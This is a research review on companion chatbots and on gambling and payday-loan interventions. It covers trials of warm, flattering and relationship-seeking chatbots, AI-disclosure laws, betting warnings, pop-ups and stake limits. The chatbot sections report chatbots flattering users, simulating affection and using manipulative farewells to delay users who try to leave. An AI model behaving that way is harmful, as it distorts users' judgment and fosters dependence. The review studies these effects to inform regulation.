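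At the first session, the relationship-seeking versions were 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points. Separation distress, by contrast, rose over the month, somewhat faster with the warmer versions, and was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking ones. By the end, people who had talked to the relationship-seeking versions also intended more strongly to seek AI companionship in future, by about 6 points. A single conversation had no effect on this intention a month later.

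In the month-long trial, 23% of participants showed signs of dependency, which means only that their wanting rose while their liking fell. This figure covers everyone in the trial, including people who talked to the coldest model. Sorting people by whether two scores rise or fall could put about a quarter in each group by chance alone. The comparison between versions is more informative. Kirk and colleagues estimate one additional person with this pattern for every 23 who talked to a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one. The figure is one in 11 when people who discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking model are compared with people who discussed politics with a relationship-avoiding one. Part of this difference may arise because the warm models started with higher ratings and had further to fall.

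The evidence on wanting has other gaps. Separation distress rose mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose the model, so it may reflect sadness at the ending rather than craving. Participants also talked on a fixed schedule, so the trial could not show whether anyone would have chosen to use the relationship-seeking models more. To test behaviour, the researchers let people spend extra time saying goodbye at the end. About 44% did, but on average people were no more likely to do so with the relationship-seeking models than with the others.

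Engagement, attachment and demand for future companionship all peaked at a moderate level of warmth, and the most effusive model put people off. The team scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 on the same scale, where 0 is unmodified Llama, 0.5 is the peak and 1 is the most effusive version. The typical 2025 model scored 0.28. Memory of earlier chats made little difference to how much people liked the model and none to their health.

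After a month, people who used relationship-seeking models had almost the same emotional and social health as people who used relationship-avoiding models. People assigned to discuss emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations, although they had found their conversations more engaging at first.

Chat logs from real users fit the idea that romance prolongs use. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a message expressing romantic interest predicted that the rest of the conversation would be more than twice as long. But people who are already absorbed in a conversation are also more likely to express romantic interest, and logs cannot separate the two explanations.

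### Flattery

Experimenters have studied agreeable replies more than any other item on Shen and Yoon's list. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic, 800 participants discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. Those it endorsed were 25% more convinced they had been right and 10% less willing to make amends. They were also 13% more likely to say they would return to the chatbot with similar questions.

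That last figure, often taken as evidence that flattery creates dependence, measures a stated intention after one conversation. The alternative was a chatbot that disapproved of the user, so people may have just disliked the criticism. The experiments had no neutral version, partly because participants tended to read neutral answers as approval.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) supplied the missing comparison by running the model's replies through it a second time to remove approving language. They assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. The chatbot groups held 12 conversations in three weeks. Participants with the flattering version came closer to preferring AI over friends and family for personal advice. They rated their satisfaction with real social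 contact at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 in the neutral group. But they did not spend less time with other people.

In a separate test, 500 people tried all three styles without labels and chose one to continue with. The flattering style was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. This resembles the Reddit accounts of easy satisfaction that Shen and colleagues collected. Unlike a slot machine, a flattering chatbot rewards users nearly every time, in this case with approval.

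Cheng and colleagues also tested whether labeling a reply as AI-written weakens the effect of its flattery, which matters for disclosure rules. They showed people identical replies attributed either to a person or to an AI. Readers trusted the supposed AI less, but its flattery swayed their judgment just as much.

### Trials that measure loneliness

Companion companies can cite experiments with favorable results. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), an earlier project led by De Freitas, participants talked to a companion every day for a week and felt less lonely after each session. They were also significantly less lonely than a control group on four of the seven days. Loneliness fell in the control group too, possibly because a daily survey can feel like someone checking in. The analysis covered only people who completed all seven days, which may have excluded those who found the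 chatbot annoying.

That benefit has been hard to find over longer periods. Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned people to 21 days of chatting with a companion or playing word games. A review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), reports no overall difference in loneliness or social health among the 183 participants. According to the trial's own paper, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 14 of the 65 people who answered a follow-up in the chatbot group had kept using the chatbot after they were no longer required to, compared with 40 of 65 who had kept playing in the word-game group.

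Four weeks later, 6 of the 65 chatbot users were still using the chatbot. This counts against the view that companions are addictive to most people, and it is one of the few measures of voluntary use in this literature. It doesn't rule out dependence in a minority, since some people did keep using it, and people who seek out a companion may respond differently from people whom researchers assign to one.

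How well a chatbot performs in an experiment depends heavily on what it is compared with. Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia had 296 first-semester students text a randomly chosen fellow student, chat with a supportive AI or write a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only texting another student reduced loneliness, and that the chatbot did no better than the journal. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* puts the reduction at about 9%. A fellow new student can become a friend, so the advantage might be smaller for a housebound person with nobody suitable to text.

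Older people are often suggested as likely beneficiaries, but the evidence on them is too limited to support a conclusion. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pooled three trials with 190 participants. Its estimate favoured the AI agents, some of which may have been robots, but the margin of error ranged from a very large benefit to a large harm.

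*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) randomly assigned users of AI assistants to stop using them for either 14 days or one day. The longer break made people less lonely and led them to socialize more. Because the assignment was random, this is better evidence than Fang's correlation that ordinary use can displace human contact. But participants knew which group they were in, and people use assistants for much besides company. A two-week break is also a far stronger measure than the break reminders that some companies offer.

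The trials suggest that talking with a companion chatbot can lift someone's mood for a while but does not usually make them less lonely over a period of weeks. They also provide little evidence of serious harm to the average adult.

### Unpredictable rewards, friction and targeting

The comparison between chatbots and the unpredictable rewards of slot machines is still only an analogy. The closest parallel in these experiments is "one more thing", which exploits the user's uncertainty about what comes next. It works like a cliffhanger, in that the user can leave once the bot has answered, whereas a variable-ratio schedule acts over hundreds of responses. Flattery and warmth also drew people in without randomness.

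The only experimental evidence that friction matters comes from the end of a conversation, where a chatbot's appeals when a user says goodbye delay departure, at least by a minute or so. No experiment has tested low friction at the start of a session, such as constant availability or a bot that writes first, although a company could easily withhold notifications from a random group of users. The flattery trials suggest that people also value a conversation that takes little social effort, which is low friction in a looser sense.

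Experiments can test whether some people are more susceptible to the effects of companion chatbots, though not whether a company pursues vulnerable customers. Ibrahim and colleagues found no stronger effects among people with weaker social ties. In an exploratory analysis, Fang and colleagues found that people more prone to emotional attachment ended up lonelier. The large trials recruited adults, mostly from the general population, so their results may not apply to adolescents or people in a mental health crisis.

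The best long-term evidence concerns simulated affection, which the usual comparison with slot machines leaves out. Kirk's trial varied this affection directly and found more attachment but no improvement in health. On present evidence, lawmakers have better grounds to restrict chatbots from pleading with users who try to leave and from displaying affection than to ban rewards at unpredictable intervals.

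## Trials of warnings, break reminders and cost disclosure

Disclosure rules appeal to lawmakers because they cost little and leave the product unchanged. By September 2026, twelve American states had passed companion chatbot laws, and all 12 require companies to tell users that they are communicating with an AI (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, 2026). Some require companies to repeat the notice during long conversations. Gambling companies and lenders have displayed warnings and price notices for much longer, and researchers have tested many of them.

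The results depend heavily on what the researchers measured, because a notice may improve people's understanding or intentions without changing what they do. In *GPRU Safer Gambling Messaging Trial* (2025), Bokobza, Faluvegi and colleagues at the Behavioural Insights Team, a public policy consultancy, showed 4,532 British gamblers a mock gambling website. Messages that presented spending limits and similar tools as normal for everyone raised the share who intended to take a protective step from 21.1% to 24.5%. But the stakes were hypothetical, and the site had none of the promotions that usually compete for a gambler's attention. Bokobza and colleagues treat this increase as an upper limit on any change in behaviour.

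A test with real customers supports their caution. The consultancy worked with a major British bank on messages about gambling, and customers engaged with the messages but did not change their behaviour (Collerton, Johnson and colleagues, 2026, *Gambling Policy and Research Unit Synthesis report*).

### Slogans

For years, the best-known warning in British gambling was "When the fun stops, stop". William Hill, Ladbrokes, Coral and Paddy Power set up the body behind it in 2014 in response to public concern about gambling advertising, according to *When the Fun Stops, Stop*, an analysis of the campaign. The psychologist Philip Newall and colleagues tested the slogan in three online experiments in which gamblers could bet real money, and *What is known about population level programs designed to address gambling-related harm*, a rapid review, reports the results. In the first experiment, people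 who saw the slogan placed 41.3% of the bets open to them, compared with 37.8% for those who did not, a difference that could be due to chance. In the second, people who saw a yellow version bet slightly more of their money than those who saw no message. In the third, there was no credible difference.

In October 2021, most of the industry adopted a new slogan, "Take time to think". Newall, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the ‘take time to think’ safer gambling message*, tested it on 2,305 online gamblers playing roulette. It had no credible effect on how much they bet, how fast they played, how many spins they made or whether they clicked for help. The slogan contained nothing gamblers didn't already know, and showing it to one group in a pop-up immediately before the game made no difference either.

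### Odds and average losses

British and Australian slot machines usually disclose the cost of play as a "return to player". A 90% return means that the machine pays out $90 of every $100 staked over the long run. Many people misread this figure. In one of the Behavioural Insights Team's trials, participants took a 93% return to mean that they would win 93 of every 100 plays.

People understand a machine's average return better when it is stated as a loss. Newall, Walasek and Ludvig (2022), in *How best to improve upon return-to-player information in gambling?*, showed each of 603 Australians one of three notices and asked what it meant. Of those who read "This game keeps 10% of all money bet on average", 79.9% picked the right answer, compared with 52.9% for the standard notice. The third group read the standard notice plus a warning that a machine takes millions of games to approach its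 average return. In that group 63.5% answered correctly, but they rated their chances of winning lowest of the three groups.

*House-edge information and a volatility warning lead to reduced gambling expenditure* (Newall, Byrne and colleagues, 2022) then measured how much people played. In the study, 2,433 American gamblers earned a $3 bonus by retyping strings of letters, and could keep the money or stake it on an online slot machine at 30 cents a spin. Those who saw the wording about what the game keeps made an average of 15.7 spins, compared with 19.3 for those who saw the return-to-player wording. The warning about long-run averages had a similar effect. Part of the reduction came from people who refused to play at all, who made up 19.0% of those shown the wording about what the game keeps and 13.3% of those shown the return-to-player wording.

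The machine kept an average of 3 cents a spin, so 3.6 fewer spins saved a player only about 11 cents. Participants also had to look at the notice for at least ten seconds before they could play, which real gambling sites rarely require. The same experiment tested a running total of the amount bet, which had no effect.

Collerton and colleagues describe a similar British result. The wording "Players of this game lose £7 for every £100 bet on average" cut the share of people who chose to play from 75% to 68%. The share who answered every question about the odds correctly rose only from 11% to 14%, so better understanding probably explains only part of the change. People with more severe gambling problems understood the odds less well than others.

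Companies can easily weaken a required notice. In *Nudge versus sludge in gambling warning labels*, Newall, Walasek and colleagues (2022) found that most British operators put the return to player in small type, in a confusing format and on obscure help screens. The Behavioural Insights Team (2022) blamed a vague rule. It says only that the information "must be easily available" before the customer commits to gamble, so an operator can argue that a help screen is enough.

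Odds labels on loot boxes are harder to interpret than cost labels on slot machines. Slot machines pay out money, so a single figure, the average loss per $100, covers the cost of playing. A loot box player usually wants one particular item, and the label gives the chance that the next box contains it, so the player has to work out what the item is likely to cost.

Many people can't do sums like this. In another trial that Collerton and colleagues describe, seven in ten people could not calculate how much they would have to bet before withdrawing the winnings from a bonus, and most guessed too low. A loot box label would probably deter more purchases if it gave the average cost of getting the item in money. This is an inference from slot machines, though, and someone who badly wants a rare character may be harder to deter than someone playing with a $3 bonus.

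### Dollar costs on loan envelopes

The best evidence that disclosure can change behaviour comes from payday lending. For *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing*, Bertrand and Morse (2011) persuaded one of the largest payday lenders in the United States to hand out cash in specially printed envelopes. The experiment ran between May and September 2008 in 77 shops across 11 states. Each shop took part for 12 days, and the envelope varied at random from day to day. Staff asked borrowers to take part, and about a fifth (1,441 people) agreed. Bertrand and Morse then tracked their borrowing in the lender's records for about four months.

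Some borrowers got the company's ordinary envelope. Others got one of three messages, and some also got a card for planning their savings. The table compares borrowers who got each message or the card with those who did not.

| Message or insert | What the borrower saw | Change in share of pay periods with a loan | Change in amount borrowed per pay period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar cost | Fees on $300 from two weeks ($45) to three months ($270), beside credit card costs of $2.50 to $15 | 5.9 points lower | $55 less |
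| Annual rate | 443% for a payday loan, beside 16% for a credit card, 18% for a car loan and 10% for a subprime mortgage | 3.5 points lower | $38 less |
| Renewals | A chart of how many times borrowers typically renew a loan before repaying it | 3.7 points lower | $28 less |
| Savings planner | A card with a magnet, listing small expenses to cut | 1.1 points lower | $11 more |

Borrowers with the ordinary envelope took out a loan in 54% of later pay periods. The dollar message lowered that to about 48%, a relative reduction of 11%, and was the only one of the four with a statistically significant effect on this measure in the main analysis. The differences between the three messages could be due to chance, so these results don't show that dollar costs work better than annual rates.

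A telephone survey of 185 of the borrowers suggests why the dollar message worked. Asked what it costs to borrow $300 for three months, about 40% did not know, and most of the others gave the fee for a single loan, around $45 to $51. They knew the posted fee but had not added up the cost of renewals, and the envelope showed them the total. Borrowers had already seen the annual rate on their paperwork, as the law required, but some confused it with the fee and thought that a $15 charge per $100 meant a rate of 15% a year.

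Borrowers received the envelope after signing for the loan, so it could affect only their next decision, whether to renew the loan or repay it. The effect of the dollar message grew from 3.5 percentage points in the first pay period to 6.4 in the second, and Bertrand and Morse suggest that people needed time to find the money to pay off the debt.

The experiment used only one lender's records, so some people may have borrowed elsewhere instead. The dollar message worked about as well in areas where the lender had few or no competitors, but these comparisons covered only 66 and 245 people. A more serious limit is that the messages affected only people who borrowed a small share of their income, according to Credit Slips' *Disclosure 2.5* (2013). People with larger loans relative to their income kept borrowing as before, perhaps because they already knew the loan was a bad deal but had no other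 way to pay for necessities such as rent.

Bertrand and Morse decline to judge whether an 11% reduction is enough. Most borrowers did not change their behavior, either because they had good reasons for borrowing or because one envelope was too weak to persuade them. A permanent rule would repeat the message at every visit, which might strengthen its effect or lead people to ignore it.

Gambling has a rough equivalent in the activity statement, a monthly summary of what a customer has bet. Collerton and colleagues tested four versions on more than 5,400 people in a simulated gambling site. After receiving a statement, people bet an average of £2.79 to £2.95 a round, depending on the version, compared with £3.00 for people who received none. Only two of the four differences were statistically significant. Still, the results are better than those for Newall's running total, possibly because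 a statement arrives between sessions rather than during a game.

### Pop-ups during play

Unlike a label, a pop-up can stop the game until the player responds. In 2011, an online gambling company began showing one to anyone who had played 1,000 slot games in a row, which takes about an hour. It told them how many games they had played and asked if they wanted to continue. *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up* (Auer and Griffiths, 2015) summarises the first evaluation, which the two had published with Malischnig in 2014. That evaluation compared 400,000 sessions from before the change with 400,000 from after it. Of the few thousand sessions that reached 1,000 games, five ended at exactly that point before the pop-up existed and 45 did afterwards.

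In 2013, the company replaced the text with a longer message that Auer and Griffiths had written. The new message added that few people play so many games, that the chance of winning does not rise with time and that a break often helps. The buttons, size and position stayed the same. Among sessions that reached 1,000 games, 75 of 11,232 (0.7%) ended there with the original text, compared with 169 of 11,878 (1.4%) with the new text. The longer message therefore stopped about one more session for every 130 in which it appeared.

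Neither comparison was randomised, but the pop-up clearly made some people leave, since few other explanations could produce a sudden peak in departures at exactly 1,000 games. Nearly everyone clicked through it, however. Of the 139 players who stopped at the longer message at least once, 98 ignored it in another session. The main measure was the end of a session, and a player could log in again an hour later.

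Reminders do better when they refer to a limit the player has chosen. *A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools Available for Electronic Gambling* describes an experiment by Stewart and Wohl in which 59 students set a spending limit and then played a virtual-reality slot machine. About 90% of those who got a pop-up reminder kept to the limit, compared with 43% of those who did not. The group was small, and students in a laboratory may feel obliged to obey a message from the experimenter. But the gap is far larger than any that a general warning has produced. A plausible reason is that the pop-up reminded people of a decision they had already made, so they did not need persuading that stopping was sensible.

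### Menus for setting a limit

British gambling sites let customers limit how much they pay into their accounts, usually through a drop-down menu that starts at £5 and may go up to £100,000 or more. The Behavioural Insights Team suspected that the high figures made people choose higher limits. In spring 2020, it worked with the gambling company bet365 to invite 45,000 customers who had no limit to set one. The customers were randomly assigned to see the usual menu, a menu with lower amounts or an empty box.

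The lower menu reduced the average limit by 45%, and the empty box reduced it by 46%. Over the next 30 days, customers who set a limit deposited an average of £446 with the usual menu, £426 with the lower one and £361 with the empty box, but these differences were not statistically significant. Only 1,731 people, 4% of those invited, set a limit. Even if the empty box reduced their deposits by £85 each a month, the average reduction across all customers invited would be little more than £3.

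In a second trial with bet365, the Behavioural Insights Team tried to strengthen customers' resolve by asking some of them to write down why they were setting a limit, or to write advice for another player, and later sending them their own words. This made no difference to deposits, and fewer people set a limit. The extra writing may have put them off, since friction discourages people from using protective tools as well as from gambling. The average limit with the ordinary design was £3,021, far more than the £446 that comparable customers had deposited in a month in the first trial, so many limits were probably too high to stop anyone.

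### Telling users that a chatbot is an AI

The notice that all 12 American laws require, that the chatbot is an AI, resembles a gambling slogan more than the cost disclosure on a payday loan envelope, because most users already know it. Someone who downloads a companion app, chooses a face for the character and pays a monthly fee rarely thinks a person is typing. The EU's AI Act waives its notice where the use of AI would be obvious to a reasonable person. Frei and Sparzynski (2025), in *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won’t Protect Users From AI Companions*, point out that this exception may cover widely recognised systems such as ChatGPT and characters that users have made themselves.

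A notice does protect people from deception, such as a bot that poses as a human on a dating site. According to Tobey and colleagues, Washington's law addresses this most directly by requiring companies to stop their chatbots from expressly claiming to be human. But knowing that a chatbot is a machine does not necessarily prevent attachment. Since 1966, researchers have observed that people attribute feelings to a conversational program even when they know it is a machine, a tendency called the ELIZA effect. Some users grieve when an update changes their companion's personality, even though they know it is software. Similarly, in an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, labelling flattery as AI-written did not weaken its effect.

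Frei and Sparzynski also warn that notices telling users they are talking to an AI can backfire. People who know this may trust the chatbot more and reveal more about themselves, particularly if they are socially anxious. If they fear another person's judgment, the notice gives them a reason to keep talking.

Repeated notices might also hurt lonely users more directly. A person may turn to a companion because nobody else is available, and a message that the companion isn't real reminds them of this without offering them anyone else. Frei and Sparzynski suggest that lawmakers consider limiting periodic reminders to emotional or intimate conversations, where attachment forms. But a sudden impersonal notice is also most likely to feel like a rejection in those conversations, so this version needs testing on lonely people before anyone requires it.

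A bill in North Carolina would require a fuller disclosure that the bot is a statistical model without emotions such as love. This would at least address the belief that the bot has feelings, which might sustain a user's attachment. But if users respond to affection they already know is simulated, a more detailed explanation won't change much.

### The three-hour reminder

New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires the AI notice at the start of every interaction and again every three hours. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbots to remind minors every three hours to take a break. Asia Times, which sets out both rules, calls the Californian reminder "a nudge rather than a barrier".

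Most conversations will end before either reminder appears. Active Character.AI users reportedly spend two hours a day on it, which would not trigger a reminder even in a single sitting. Auer and Griffiths summarise studies of gambling pop-ups that appeared after 15 to 60 minutes, and conclude that an hour is about right for people who play excessively. A teenager who starts chatting at ten in the evening will already have lost sleep by the time a reminder appears three hours later.

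New York's notice also lacks the features of the disclosures that worked. The dollar message gave borrowers a sum they had not calculated, before they decided whether to borrow again. New York's opening notice comes before the conversation but doesn't state a cost. The later notice might interrupt the user if it covered the screen and required an answer, but a line of text in the chat would be easy to scroll past. California's reminder is closer to the slot machine pop-up because it proposes a break. If it worked as well as that pop-up, between 7 and 14 of every 1,000 conversations that reached the three-hour mark would end there. That is only a rough guide, since a slot machine player who is losing money has a reason to stop that a chatbot user doesn't.

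A better reminder would use methods from the trials that changed behaviour. The app could ask users at the start of the week how long they want to spend on it, and interrupt them when they reach that time. It could also add up their hours, as the fees were added up on the envelope. A weekly summary, shown before the next conversation begins, could tell someone who uses the app for two hours a day that this comes to 730 hours a year, or about 30 full days. Newall's running total had no effect on gamblers, so a clock in the corner of the screen would probably achieve less than these reminders. Companies could test each version on random groups of users and measure hours of use over the following month, along with loneliness, in case the reminders do harm.

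Any gain could easily be lost if the bot were then free to answer with one of the manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues studied. The draft measures that China's internet regulator released in December 2025 include an article, quoted by Asia Times, that requires providers to offer a convenient way out and to stop the service promptly when a user asks to leave. Under such a rule, a user who agrees to take a break can leave without having to argue with the bot.

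## Before-and-after studies of limits on gambling machines

A government usually imposes a hard limit on a whole market on a single date, whereas a company can show different notices to different customers at random. Researchers studying a hard limit therefore have to compare people's behaviour before and after that date. These studies cover heavy gamblers playing with their own money over months or years, which laboratory studies can rarely do.

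Before-and-after studies can also mislead. Suppose spending on gambling machines is already falling by 5% a year, then falls by 7% in the year after a new rule. The rule seems to account for only about 2 points of that fall, and a recession in the same year could explain those. If gamblers moved to betting websites, a study that counts only machine spending will show a benefit that doesn't exist. Governments also tend to act when a problem is at its worst, and some improvement is then likely even without a new rule. Comparison with a similar region whose rules didn't change would help to separate these explanations, but most of the studies below had no comparison region.

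### Norway removes its slot machines

In 2001, more than 100 private companies ran about 19,000 slot machines in Norway, in places such as shopping centres, grocery shops and bus stations. Engebø, Torsheim and Pallesen (2021), in *Regulatory Measures' Effect on Gambling Participation*, describe how the government replaced these with machines run by a state-owned monopoly, Norsk Tipping. The private companies challenged the monopoly in three levels of Norwegian courts and lost. Before the final verdict, the government banned banknotes in the machines from 1 July 2006, so players had to use coins. The private machines were removed at the end of June 2007. Norsk Tipping introduced its replacements mainly from 2009, and installed only about a fifth as many. These terminals, called Multix, work only with a personal card. A central server enforces a maximum loss, and players can set lower limits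 or exclude themselves.

The banknote ban made money slower to load but did not change the games or odds. Hansen and Rossow compared school surveys of about 60,000 teenagers in total, taken before and after the ban. According to *A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools Available for Electronic Gambling*, teenagers played slot machines 20% less often after the ban, and the proportion of problem gamblers fell by 20%. They also gambled 10% less often overall, so they had not simply switched to other games. The heaviest gamblers seem to have changed most. *Responsible product design to mitigate excessive gambling*, a scoping review, reports that the share gambling at least 80 times a year fell about three times as much as the share gambling at least 20 times a year.

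The Sydney experiment with banknotes found no such change among problem gamblers, but its players, unlike Norwegians, could move to an unmodified machine nearby. The Norwegian results are less consistent over a longer period. *Game over?*, a thesis on Norwegian adolescents, found that gambling fell after both the banknote ban and the removal of the machines, but problem gambling showed no steady decline. Other changes in the gambling market may therefore explain part of the fall.

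Engebø and colleagues combined telephone surveys of 28,251 people aged 15 and over in the general population. The table gives the estimated share who had played each type of game in the past year.

| Type of gambling | 2005–2007 | 2008–2013 | 2014–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot machines, later Multix terminals | 18.7% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| Bingo halls | 1.7% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Foreign websites | 3.6% | 4.2% | 4.5% |
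| Online casino games, bingo and scratch cards | 0.7% | 1.6% | 5.6% |
| Any gambling | 82.1% | 76.3% | 72.7% |

Machine gambling almost vanished after the ban, and it did not recover when the new terminals arrived. Gambling on foreign websites rose by 0.6 percentage points, while machine gambling fell by 17, so few people appear to have switched to those websites. The fall in gambling of any kind is harder to attribute to the ban. More than 90% of machine players also gambled in other ways, so removing the machines would by itself have turned only one or two people in every 100 into non-gamblers, but the share of people who gambled at all fell by nearly 6 points and then kept falling.

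These surveys counted players rather than money, and their response rates were low, at about 10% in June 2010 and 4% in June 2020. Total gambling turnover and calls to the national helpline also fell significantly, which is consistent with the survey results.

The evidence on people with gambling problems is mixed. In *Gambling Behaviour and the Prevalence of Gambling Problems in Adult EGM Gamblers*, Lund (2009) surveyed 1,293 former machine players twice in 2007 and found that they gambled less and had fewer problems after the ban. Following the same people is a strength, but people chosen because they gamble tend to gamble somewhat less later on, even without a ban. *Changes in Norwegian gambling habits and the influence of the ban*, by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, describes two surveys of the general population that found no significant change in problem gambling. Such surveys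 can easily miss a change because they include few people with gambling problems. If 1% of people have a gambling problem, a sample of 3,000 contains about 30 of them. In a follow-up, SINTEF found that the ban had helped about half of the machines' frequent users.

Some of the others probably moved to different games. Most patients at a gambling clinic in Bergen had played slot machines before the ban, but only a third had afterwards, according to Science Norway. Internet gambling and sports betting took the machines' place. These figures don't show how many people switched, because the share who had played slot machines would also fall if former slot players stopped needing treatment.

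Norway later tried to curb the substitutes. In 2014, the state-owned operator Norsk Tipping launched online casino games with compulsory loss limits. Online play then rose sharply while the use of foreign sites barely changed, so the state's games probably attracted new players as well as keeping some away from foreign sites. In 2021, the government banned advertising by foreign operators. Science Norway's *Foreign gaming companies were banned from advertising* reports that the group with the most severe gambling problems has since halved in size.

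A partial cut in the number of machines may reduce gambling much less than Norway's removal of all of them did. When South Australia restricted the number allowed in each venue, gambling revenue rose, according to the scoping review. Gamblers can still find a free machine after a partial cut unless every machine is usually occupied.

### The £2 stake in British betting shops

British betting shops have terminals that offer both roulette and slot games. On 1 April 2019, the government cut the maximum stake on terminal roulette from £100 to £2. A player could spin every 20 seconds, or 180 times an hour, and the shop keeps an average of 2.7% of roulette stakes. Someone who bet £100 on every spin staked £18,000 an hour and lost £486 on average. At £2 a spin, the hourly stakes are £360 and the average loss is £9.72.

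Few people played that fast. The UK Government's *Evaluation of Gaming Machine*, a study of an earlier rule, found an average of about 37 seconds between roulette spins, or 97 spins an hour. At that pace, the expected hourly loss at the maximum stake fell from £261 to £5.22. The maximum loss per hour still fell by 98%, a reduction that can be calculated without a study.

But the new rule did not affect the slot games on the same terminals, which already had a £2 limit. According to the trade blog BTC, these slots run one game every 2.5 seconds and typically return 90% of stakes. BTC's *Gaming Machines* adds that the rules also allowed companies to offer roulette at that speed.

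| Game on the terminal | Maximum stake | Fastest play | Average share kept | Expected loss per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roulette before the cut | £100 | 20 seconds | 2.7% | £486 |
| Roulette after the cut | £2 | 20 seconds | 2.7% | £9.72 |
| Roulette under the slot game rules | £2 | 2.5 seconds | 2.7% | £77.76 |
| Slot game | £2 | 2.5 seconds | 10% | £288 |

A roulette player who switched to slot games after the cut could therefore still lose hundreds of pounds in an evening. The Gambling Commission, the regulator, later found that 69% of sessions on these slot games with losses above £500 lasted more than an hour. That is partly because losing £500 at £2 a game usually takes a long time, but a low stake still doesn't protect someone who plays for hours. The Commission's chief executive had already warned in *Government review of gaming machines and social responsibility measures published*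 (2018) that the stake cut alone would not be enough.

Bookmakers also tried to get around the rule. The Racing Post reported that, as it took effect, Betfred introduced a virtual cycling game based on a roulette wheel, with bets of up to £500, and Paddy Power introduced Pick 'n' 36, in which customers bet up to £100 on numbers from 1 to 36. The Week's *Bookies are ‘cheating’ new rules with roulette-style games* quoted Betfred's defence that these were "over-the-counter bets" and not machine games. This is a clear case of reclassification, because the limit applied to a type of machine and the companies offered much the same bet outside that definition.

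Both companies withdrew their games within a few days, by 2 April, after a warning from the regulator. A third bookmaker had been about to launch one. In *Following a warning from the regulator two major high street bookmakers* (2019), the Gambling Commission judged new products by the "spirit and intention" of the rules and said it might investigate the senior staff responsible. If it could have enforced only the wording of the rules, it would have had to wait for a new definition.

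Zarb-Cousin, a campaigner, recalls industry warnings that 4,500 shops and 20,000 jobs were at risk, and argues in *Bookies warnings to government exposed as false* that the first official figures after the cut showed a far smaller effect. The Regulatory Policy Committee, which checks the British government's impact assessments, cited an expected cost to business of £540 million a year. The terminals had been earning about £1.8 billion, roughly 30% of it from slot games. The other £1.26 billion or so came from roulette and similar games, so the government evidently did not expect bookmakers to lose all of that revenue. A fall in terminal revenue would not measure the fall in harm unless researchers also knew where the players went.

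### British rules for online slots

In October 2021, the Gambling Commission limited the speed of online slot games. Lewis Silkin's *A prime slot*, a law firm's summary, lists four bans: spins shorter than 2.5 seconds, autoplay, features that speed up play or give players an illusion of control, and celebrating returns no greater than the stake. Companies also had to show customers how long they had played and how much they had spent.

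Gambling Commission's *Assessment of online games design changes* (2023) compared company data for the six months before the rules with the six months after.

| Measure | Six months before | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per month | 32.6 million | 39.2 million |
| Sessions longer than an hour | 7.8% | 6.9% |
| Total spins | 35.6 billion | 36.5 billion |
| Spins above £2 | 3.9% | 3.3% |
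| Accounts losing more than £200 in a month | 10.3% | 10.0% |
| Accounts losing more than £1,000 in a month | 1.9% | 1.7% |

The Commission concluded that play had become less intense. Dividing total spins by sessions gives an average of about 182 spins per session before the rules and 155 afterwards, which supports this. But the number of sessions grew enough that total spins rose by 2.5%. The number of sessions over an hour also rose, by about 6%, though their share of all sessions fell. More short visits by occasional players would lower both the average and that share even if no heavy player changed their behaviour.

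It is hard to say how much the rules contributed. The two periods fell in different seasons and different stages of the Covid pandemic. Some companies had voluntarily adopted similar rules before October, which would make the effect look smaller than it was. Some companies also introduced their own maximum stakes, which could explain the fall in large bets. People who played more slowly than one spin every 2.5 seconds would not have noticed the speed limit.

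The assessment is more useful on unwanted side effects. The Commission had worried that players might respond to slower games by betting more per spin, playing for longer or opening a second game in another tab. In its surveys, the share of slot players who used several tabs or accounts at once fell from 31% to 22%, and enjoyment did not decline. A few people complained about the loss of autoplay, and some of them mentioned auto-clickers, programs that press the button for the player. The share who had recently had a gambling binge was 33% both just before the rules and six months later. Each survey reached only about 300 slot players and asked them about the past year, so the surveys could easily have missed a real change.

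The 2021 rules set no maximum stake. The government added one in 2025, more than four years after it began the review of gambling law described in its *Online Slots Stake Limit Impact Assessment*. The limit has been £5 a spin for adults aged 25 and over since April 2025, and £2 for those aged 18 to 24 since May. Most other online casino games have had to last at least five seconds since January 2025. On a slot game that keeps 5% of stakes, someone who bets £5 every 2.5 seconds still loses an average of £360 an hour. The limit affects few spins, since nearly 97% were already at £2 or less by early 2022, but larger bets account for a disproportionate share of the money.

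The stake limit should be easier to evaluate than the 2021 rules because it differs by age. Researchers could compare customers just under 25 with those just over 25, who are alike in most other ways.

### Cash machines and voluntary limits in Victoria

The Australian state of Victoria has tried both compulsory and optional rules on gambling machines, known locally as "pokies". From July 2012, venues had to remove their cash machines, which had let customers withdraw $200 at a time and up to $400 a day. Gamblers could still get cash in the venue through EFTPOS, the card payment system, but most found it inconvenient. Spending on pokies fell by 7%, according to Parliament of Australia's *Addressing harms from pokies*, with no sign that people spent more on other gambling. Victorians had spent about $2.7 billion on pokies in 2010–11, so 7% is roughly $190 million a year.

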